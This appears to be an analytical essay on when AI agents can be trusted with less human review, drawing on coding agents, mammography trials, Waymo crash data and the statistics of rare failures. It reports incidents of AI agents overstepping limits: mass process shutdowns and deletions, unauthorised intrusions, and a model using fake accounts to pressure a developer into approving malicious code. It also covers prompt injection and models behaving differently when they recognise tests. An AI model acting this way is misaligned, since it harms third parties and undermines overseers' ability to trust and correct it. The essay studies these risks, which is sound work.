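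Anthropic's incidents show that the agent still needs a check. During one long internal session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. Auto mode, the automated check, stopped it. Auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, so Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes production changes. Human reviewers do sometimes stop an agent's harmful change, as one did in a case the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026.

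The companies Anthropic names as users of auto mode also still have people review the work. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages, then hand engineers a finished code change to review. Agents at the self-driving company Nuro work through the night and leave their changes for people to review in the morning. In both cases, people now review the finished work instead of each command. There may also be more to review, since business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code changes than others, though keener users may have adopted it first.

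Testing whether a more reliable agent needs less checking requires comparing agents with the checks removed. One of Anthropic's other tests did this almost by accident. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, a web page or file contained malicious instructions, such as an order to send private data to an attacker. With auto mode on, none of the attacks worked against Anthropic's three newest models at the time. With no permission check at all, they worked 0.09% of the time on average. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks worked 19.03% of the time with no check and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer.

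On this test, an unreviewed agent that rarely fell for the attacks was much safer than a reviewed one that often did. This directly supports the reliability argument, but only for one kind of failure. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result doesn't show how either company's agents would fare against attacks tailored to them. OpenAI also updated its reviewer soon after the test.

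### What people do as agents improve

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among the company's own staff between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell by about 40%, from 5.4 to 3.3.

The reliability argument predicts this change, but the figures can't establish that better reliability caused it. The staff were also gaining experience with the tool and may have changed which tasks they gave it. Claude judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded. The interventions include corrections, answers and changes of mind as well as reviews. Among the wider public, experienced users had moved some of their attention from approving to monitoring.

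The study's data from other companies' agents are less encouraging. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. If people were stepping back because errors had become rare, they would presumably do so first on simple tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users both take on harder tasks and give agents more freedom. The difficulty of approving every step may explain why people review less, but it doesn't show that reviewing less is safe.

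Two other findings suggest how an organisation could keep the most useful reviews. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, so requiring human approval for all of them might mean very few reviews. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. Sometimes it asked for approval, but more often it offered a choice of approaches or asked for test results and other diagnostic information. An agent that asks at the right moments would direct human attention to where it is most useful. However, the study did not test whether Claude does this, and an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

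Programming is also unusually easy to oversee this way, because people can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and usually restore that version if it fails. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approving each step may be slower in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Fewer radiologists per mammogram

Breast cancer screening is one of those fields, and unlike the Claude Code studies, it has a large randomised trial that followed people long enough to see what reviewers had missed. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial, in Sweden, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

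In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. Low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. This cut their reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers detected at screening or within the next two years, compared with 73.8% for double reading. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women got the all-clear. Screening with AI took little more than half the human work of double reading.

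The most important measure was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12% fewer. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced them. It did show, as intended, that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the two years afterwards, although the groups were almost the same size. Many of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Some were probably dangerous cancers that radiologists found early, which is the purpose of screening, and others might never have done harm. Both kinds count as successes in the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%, so interval cancers are the safer guide to whether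 less reading made screening worse, and they give no sign that it did.

The trial supports a version of the case for less review, in which an AI determines how much human attention each case gets. This arrangement resembles the earlier example of an agent whose errors were concentrated in an identifiable 1% of its work. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI. The program both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, and it is unclear how much each function contributed to the result. The trial used one AI system and one type of scanner, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same result from a single reading.

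Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to removing the human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI and radiologists read the same mammograms, and that one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found about 2% fewer than the two radiologists, with a range from 7% fewer to 4% more, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. These figures compare what each arrangement would have detected, so they don't show what happens to patients once a clinic stops having people read mammograms.

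### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxi companies have gone further in removing human oversight. They first tested their cars with a safety driver, who sat behind the wheel and could take over, and then removed the driver. Waymo now has a long record of operating without safety drivers.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million rider-only miles. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, calculated from police reports and mileage records. Human Progress lists the main results, including 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

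Driverless cars are hard to compare with human drivers because their crashes are reported under different rules, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. American drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. The IIHS, a safety institute that insurers fund, made its own adjustments for this, and Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for driverless cars. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because of differences in what gets reported.

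Insurance claims avoid most of the reporting problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. Police reports, insurance claims and an outside institute's findings together make it hard to doubt that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do on the roads where they operate.

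These studies establish that the AI makes errors less often than a human driver, but they don't show that a safety driver would be useless. They compare Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars plus a person ready to brake. A safety driver who prevented a few crashes and caused none would still make the cars safer. But a safety driver costs about as much as a taxi driver for every hour on the road, and has to watch for rare errors, which people do badly, and then react within a second or two. Even without a comparison to cars with safety drivers, the case for removing the human reviewer is strong for this task.

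Waymo has also limited its cars to city roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their good record is that of a system with restricted authority. By March 2026, that record covered more than 220 million miles in five cities, with 94% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. These crashes matter most but are also the rarest, so even after this much driving, the evidence is weaker for fatal crashes than for minor ones.

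## How many trials does it take to show that failures are rare?

Waymo's fatal crashes are hard to judge because they are rare, and the same problem arises with any AI that seldom errs. The most direct way to estimate its error rate, p, is to let it act many times and count its errors. The lower p is, the more actions someone has to watch.

### The rule of three

If an AI's true error rate is p and errors in different trials are independent, the chance that it completes n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. An AI with a 1% error rate would complete ten trials without an error about 90% of the time, so ten clean trials are almost no evidence that an AI's error rate is below 1%. It would complete 299 without an error only about 5% of the time, so statisticians conventionally treat 299 clean trials as ruling out an error rate of 1% or more "with 95% confidence".

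To find the number of clean trials for any other error rate, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Equivalently, after n trials with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If one error occurs, the test needs more trials. At a failure rate of p, the chance of at most one error in n trials is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1), which falls to 5% when n is about 4.7/p.

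| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A team should choose its test length in advance, because a team that keeps extending a test until the AI passes will accept bad systems more than 5% of the time. Good systems also often fail the test. An AI that errs once in 2,000 trials meets a standard of one error in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. Even an AI with a tenth of the allowed error rate fails about a quarter of the time.

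The trials also have to be independent. If a team runs 100 tasks 30 times each, and the AI either always succeeds or always fails at each task, the 3,000 runs give only as much evidence as 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3% rather than 0.1%.

Reviewers may also miss errors. If they catch a fraction d of them, a record of n trials with no known errors supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/(dn). The testers in Anthropic's trial caught 13.6% of errors, which gives a bound of about 22/n, so they would need more than seven times as many trials as a perfect reviewer to support the same bound. A long history of users clicking "approve" is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

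### Why evidence is scarcest where the stakes are highest

A high-stakes action needs a longer test because its break-even error rate is lower. In the earlier example of a $2 review, the break-even rate is 0.44% if an error costs $1,000 and 4.4 in a million if it costs $1 million. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below break-even takes about 680 trials without an error in the first case and about 681,000 in the second.

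High-stakes actions are also less common. An agent that takes 200 of the $1,000 actions a day would complete its 680 trials in four days. If it makes 20 of the $1 million changes a week, it would need about 650 years to complete the trials for those. Each of those trials also risks the loss the company is trying to avoid, so someone would have to keep reviewing the changes during the test.

A 95% bound is stricter than the break-even rule requires. The value of a review depends on the average of the possible error rates, weighted by how likely the company thinks each one is. If the company starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, that average is 1/(n + 2) after n trials without an error. About 227,000 such trials would then be enough for the $1 million changes, which would still take more than 200 years. A company that wants to cap its risk of ruin will also care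 about the upper bound.

Aviation has an even stricter standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years for a single system running continuously.

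### Aircraft software and driverless cars

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would average about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy could expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years, and the researchers pointed out that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

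One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Testing faster than real time is more promising, at least for slow systems. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so testers can do little to speed it up. But if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the first failure in about 16 months. An AI agent that makes occasional high-stakes decisions is more like the slow system. However, as Butler and Finelli noted, testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, and for an agent's decisions that may take far longer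 than running the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled that their discussions began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that such extreme reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

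A clean record is weaker evidence of future reliability than people might expect. Someone who starts with no view about the error rate and sees 3,000 clean trials should give only about even odds that the next 3,000 will all be clean too.

The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. The paper found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

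That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the true death rate of driverless cars were 20% below that of human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, or for 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. For a 5% improvement, it would have to drive 215 billion miles. More common events require much less driving. A fleet could show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

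The number of miles required also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components. Using it here would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time.

### Ways to need fewer trials

A company may need fewer trials if it has good reasons to trust a system before testing it. Suppose it is 90% sure that an agent errs no more than once in a million actions, perhaps because engineers have proved that the surrounding software blocks most harmful steps. The company makes the worst possible assumption about the other 10%. After n clean trials, the worst case is an error rate of about one in n, because an agent with that rate had a fair chance of passing every trial but still errs often enough to do harm later. On these assumptions, about 12,000 clean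 trials bring the average error rate below 4.4 in a million, compared with 227,000 for someone who started with no view.

Most of that reduction comes from the 90%, so it is only as well justified as that figure. The figure is hard to justify for a large language model, because nobody can yet calculate the model's error rate from its internal workings.

An agent might propose a harmful action once in 1,000 times, and an automated check might miss one harmful action in 1,000. A few thousand trials of each could support those two rates. Together they imply that only one action in a million should cause harm, as long as the check is no more likely to miss the agent's harmful actions than the ones it was tested on.

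Butler and Finelli examined the same independence assumption for aircraft that run several separately written versions of a program and choose an output by vote. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate about three system failures per 100 million hours, but the true rate would be hundreds of times higher. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. The only sure way to learn how often two safeguards fail together is to test them together, which requires about as many trials as before.

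Minor failures happen often enough to measure, and their rate may predict the rate of serious ones. American roads had about 70 reported injuries for every death in Kalra and Paddock's figures. If driverless cars kept to that ratio, a low injury rate would imply a low death rate. But an AI may fail in different ways from people. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, which could cause serious crashes in a fleet that had previously had few minor ones.

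Interventions by safety drivers are another kind of near miss. When a driver takes the wheel, engineers can work out whether the car would have crashed, if they can reconstruct what it would have done next. For agents, the harmful commands that an automated check blocks could also count as near misses. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an average can hide severe cases, since an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They therefore leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score and treat them as a separate limit.

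A simulator can run millions of trials without endangering anyone, so it is the obvious choice for testing high-stakes actions. Its results are informative only if it includes the situations in which the AI would fail, about as often as they occur in real use, and if the AI behaves the same way in simulation. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation alongside road testing but expect uncertainty to remain even with both.

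When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's driverless cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles in testing. Large fleets can gather experience quickly, and Waymo's has now driven more than 220 million miles without a safety driver. But Kalra and Paddock asked what test driving could establish before the public used the cars, and test driving can still establish very little about death rates. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers, so people had to accept the risk before that evidence existed.

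A popular AI agent could complete 3 million actions much faster than a fleet of cars could drive 3 million miles. But pooling the results from all its users assumes that the agent does similar work everywhere and that users report its errors. Companies may prefer not to report some errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong records.

### More reliable than which humans?

Claiming that an AI is more reliable than people requires counting human errors too, on the same tasks, by the same standard and at the same severity. Driving has some of the best available records of human error, but Kalra and Paddock still found several problems with them.

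One problem is that many human drivers' crashes go unreported, which also complicated the Waymo comparisons. The official American figure was 190 crashes per 100 million miles, but an estimate that included unreported crashes was 382. A driverless fleet that recorded every crash, however minor, and had 250 per 100 million miles would look about a third worse than human drivers by the official figure and about a third better by the fuller estimate.

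The human death rate also depends on which drivers and vehicles are counted. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so leaving them out lowers the human death rate that the AI has to match. Alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, so an AI that only matches the average driver is probably worse than a sober, attentive one. The right comparison is with whoever would otherwise be driving, which for a taxi company is presumably a sober professional.

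Human performance also changes. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of safer vehicles, so an AI that beat the drivers of one decade might not beat those of the next. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly to find the minimum number of test miles. The rate is an estimate, and accounting for its uncertainty would require more miles.

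Most office work has no comparable records. A company may log everything its agent does without knowing how often its staff paid the wrong invoice or overwrote a colleague's file. Even if it had both counts, comparing them could be misleading, because an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the staff could still do more damage if its mistakes are much more serious.

### When the answer key is wrong

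Counting errors requires a correct answer to compare with, but people may not agree on one for an agent's actions because they tolerate different levels of risk. Even Turan's three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky (a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Markers can make mistakes even when a physics problem has a definite answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such problems from experts, all unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but the markers at first counted several of those answers as wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. If there were four such answers, the first marking would have put the error rate at 10% instead of 2%.

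(A test of 50 problems can't establish a very low error rate in any case. With one error in 50, the 95% upper bound is about 9%.)

A larger audit found the same problem in established tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine questions from six such tests. The physicists looked at 250 questions from four of the tests for which the markers had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed 143 of these failures to faulty questions or solutions, 95 to the marking, and only 12 to the AI's own errors. The markers sometimes rejected a correct formula because the AI had written it in a different form.

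Both corrections favoured the AI, partly because of which answers people rechecked. Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking solutions that disagreed with the AI, and on those four tests Ansari and colleagues audited only answers marked wrong. Neither procedure would find a case where the AI and the answer key made the same mistake. Such cases should be rare when the answer is a long number that nobody could guess. But some of the experts in *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so their answers weren't fully independent of the AI's.

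If 1% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect AI will appear to fail about 30 times in 2,995 trials, so the test can't support an error rate of one in 1,000 until someone investigates those failures. Experts can feasibly settle 30 disputed cases. Finding a wrong answer that the marker accepted is much harder, because it looks like all the other accepted answers. As AI improves, a larger share of its apparent errors will be mistakes by the marker, but a marker who therefore sides with the AI in every dispute is no longer measuring its error rate.

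### What a new version does to old evidence

A test record without failures applies to the version of the system that was tested. Butler and Finelli noted that even a bug fix produces a new program, so testers must either start again or predict its reliability from the old program's results. AI developers change far more than one bug between versions, and the changes are not necessarily all improvements. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. They argue that developers need to evaluate reliability separately, because more capable models are not automatically more reliable.

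Suppose an agent has completed 3 million trials without an error, and its developer then updates the model. If there is a 10% chance that the update introduced a fault that causes one error in 1,000 trials, the new version's expected error rate is about 100 in a million. A longer record from the old version would not reduce that figure, since the old version never had the fault. About 3,000 clean trials of the new version would reduce it to roughly 6 in a million. The old record is still a reason to expect the new version to work well if the update did no damage.

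Changing an agent's tools can have a similar effect even when the model stays the same. In *TheoPhysEval*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems both with and without web access, but not the same 46. With web access, it took the wrong starting data from a relevant paper on one problem that it had solved without the web. Chandra and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, an unchanged score does not mean the agent fails on the same tasks as before.

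Frequent updates make high-stakes actions especially hard to test. If a company gets a new model every three months, an agent that makes 20 high-stakes changes a week will make about 260 before the next version arrives. If all of them succeed, the company can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.1%. The company could keep the older version for those changes, if the developer still offers it, but even 20 years with the same model would give it only about 21,000 trials.

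## When does a good record fail to predict the next high-stakes action?

Even a long record from an unchanged agent can mislead if most of it comes from actions unlike the next one. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 99.9% are routine and 0.1% are high-stakes. It gets 0.01% of the routine actions wrong and 90% of the high-stakes ones:

| | Actions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
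| Routine | 999,000 | about 100 | 0.01% |
| High-stakes | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

The agent is correct 99.9% of the time overall, but it fails at nine out of ten of the actions a person would most want to check. If a high-stakes error costs $1 million and the reviewer catches half of all errors, as in the earlier example, reviewing one of these actions is worth about $450,000. Using the average error rate instead would put the value at about $498.

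Somebody would probably soon notice a 90% failure rate on high-stakes actions, but a 1% rate would be much easier to miss. It would add only ten errors to the 100 routine ones, raising the overall error rate from 0.010% to 0.011%. Reviewing a $1 million action would be worth about $5,000, but an estimate based on the overall error rate would be about $53.

The overall error rate can also fall while high-stakes errors increase. In the original example, suppose an update cuts routine errors from 100 to 10 but raises high-stakes errors from 900 to 950. The overall error rate falls by 4%, so a company that tracks only that number will think the update helped.

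To find this kind of problem, testing high-stakes actions matters more than testing a large number of actions. A random sample of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no high-stakes actions, whereas testing ten high-stakes actions would reveal about nine errors. But someone has to know in advance which actions are high-stakes, and this isn't always obvious. For example, a command to delete old files can look routine even when one of the files is the only copy.

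The choice of denominator matters just as much in real records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, which works out at one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic had found three of the four cases among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. (Anthropic was looking for incidents, not estimating an error rate.)

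### Twelve measures instead of one

Rabanser and colleagues replaced the single average with twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when a tool breaks, a database changes its format or a user rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as one against changing a booking without permission, and how serious the violations are.

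Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they succeed at a given task. One measure of this outcome consistency gives an agent a score of (2s − 1)² for a task, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. The first always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The second has an 80% chance of success at every task, so it scores 0.36. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, or review only those. The second agent could fail at any task, so none is safe to leave unreviewed, although running it twice and comparing the answers would expose many of its errors.

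The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of it, and made tools fail at random with 20% probability.

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to rewording, which is a problem for a company whose customers all phrase things differently.

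Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 80% confidence about everything and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which actions to check. To be useful for that, confidence has to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues measure separately as discrimination. On GAIA, discrimination had not noticeably improved, and it was worse in some of the newest models. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will be better at identifying the actions a person should check.

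They keep safety out of their overall score because averaging it in would obscure rare but severe violations. An agent that commits a violation of the worst kind in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 for safety, and averaging this with the other three groups would lower its overall score by only a quarter of a percentage point. The separate safety score also obscures severe violations, though to a lesser degree. It multiplies how often violations happen by how serious they are, with a weight of 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a severe one, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. This treats exposing a customer's private data as only four times as bad as a small slip. For high-stakes work, the number of severe violations is more useful than the score.

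The headline result also leaves out safety, which makes it look worse than the full results. Recent models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones, and the most capable models from each company followed them best. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. So the failures most like high-stakes errors became rarer as models improved, although 26 tasks are far too few to show how rare they are.

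The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They did not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have narrowed since. Part of the gap must close if accuracy keeps rising, because an agent that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent.

### One agent, many error rates

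OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that over one eleven-week period, the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

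An overall success rate for these agents would depend mainly on what people asked them to do. If 80% of the jobs were monitoring and 20% were serving code, the agents would succeed 68% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the same agents would succeed 36% of the time. OpenAI's figures for improvement have a similar weakness. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' rate of success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents.

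These percentages are not error rates as the term is used in the break-even formula. An agent that gets stuck and asks for help has failed to finish unaided, but it has only taken some of its user's time. An agent that delivers faulty serving code that looks finished may do far more harm. The 25% figure doesn't distinguish between these failures, so it can't show how much review the serving code needs. It does show that a good record at monitoring is poor evidence of how well an agent will write serving code.

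Employers also have to predict from people's records how they will handle higher-stakes work, but they have more practice judging people than AI agents. They know roughly which skills go together in people, so a firm that promotes a good bookkeeper to financial controller is making a reasonable guess. AI agents' strengths are distributed differently, so guesses that work for employees may not work for agents.

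### Random errors and selective errors

The agent's errors could depend on whether it is being tested, as well as on the task. Enough tests will reveal how common a random error is, because it is as likely in a test as in the same job done for real. But they will underestimate a selective error, which happens mainly outside tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars had this kind of fault by design. Their software recognised the laboratory emissions test and fully controlled the exhaust only during it. Measurements on the road exposed the difference, which more laboratory tests would have missed.

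An AI could develop selective errors without anyone designing them. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that a grader (a person or a program) scores highly. Scoring well and doing the job well usually require the same behaviour, so training results don't show which of the two a model has learned. The difference appears in work the grader can't see, for example when an agent reports a job as finished and nothing checks whether it is. More worryingly, a system with aims its developers did not intend could behave well whenever it recognises a test and badly when an action matters.

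More tests of the same kind would not rule out errors that appear only in real use. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent is sound and errs once in a million actions. It sees a 9% chance that the agent is generally unreliable and errs once in 100 actions of every kind. It gives the remaining 1% to selective error, in which the agent never fails a test but fails in one out of ten real high-stakes actions.

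The agent then passes 1,000 tests without an error. An ordinarily unreliable agent would almost never do that, so the 9% chance that this agent is one falls almost to zero. A selective agent would always pass, so the chance of selective error rises slightly, to 1.1%. The expected failure rate for a real high-stakes action falls only from 0.19% to 0.11%, which is still about 250 times the break-even rate for a $1 million action. Another million clean tests would raise the chance of selective error to about 2.9%, because even a sound agent would probably have made a mistake by then.

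Review would stop being worthwhile only if the company put the chance of selective error below about 1 in 30,000, and no number of these tests can bring its estimate that low. The 1% starting estimate is invented. Someone who started at one in a million would conclude from the same 1,000 tests that the agent needs no review. Most of the disagreement about selective error is over this starting estimate, which has to come from some other kind of evidence.

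There is some evidence that models behave badly in ways their developers did not intend, but less evidence on whether they do so selectively. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. These results do not give an error rate for ordinary work, since the testers had given the model a hacking task and internet access, and it ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

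Newer models behaved better in the investigation that followed, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved the models or they had recognised that they were being evaluated. The scores would look the same either way, but the good results should carry over to real use if training produced them and may not carry over at all if the models recognised the evaluation.

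A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its own transcripts, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. If the models acted on what the testers told them, they did real damage because they thought they were in a test.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, the tests meant to show whether a model behaves as intended. This evidence establishes that a good score on a test the model can recognise as a test is weaker evidence than the same score on one it can't tell from real work. It does not establish that a model in general use is hiding long-term aims of its own.

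### Safe because it is not capable enough

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, where a model has harmful aims or tendencies wherever people use it, from context-dependent misalignment, where they appear only in some situations. Selective error is mainly context-dependent, though a model with pervasive harmful aims could also hide them during tests. Anthropic considers severe, undetected pervasive misalignment very unlikely and the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment low. It lists several limitations, including that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

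METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They described the review as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

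Limited capability is a good reason for confidence while it lasts, but relying on it conflicts with the argument for less review. Under that argument, risk falls as models improve because they make fewer random errors. But improvement can also add risk, because a better model is more able to recognise a test and do damage unnoticed. An upgrade could therefore make an agent safer to leave alone on routine work while removing the main reason to believe that it won't fail selectively at high-stakes work. METR's later capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so a company might not notice when limited capability is no longer a reason for confidence.

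Google DeepMind had made a similar argument about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, covered scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It used tests to argue that the model did not have enough of both.

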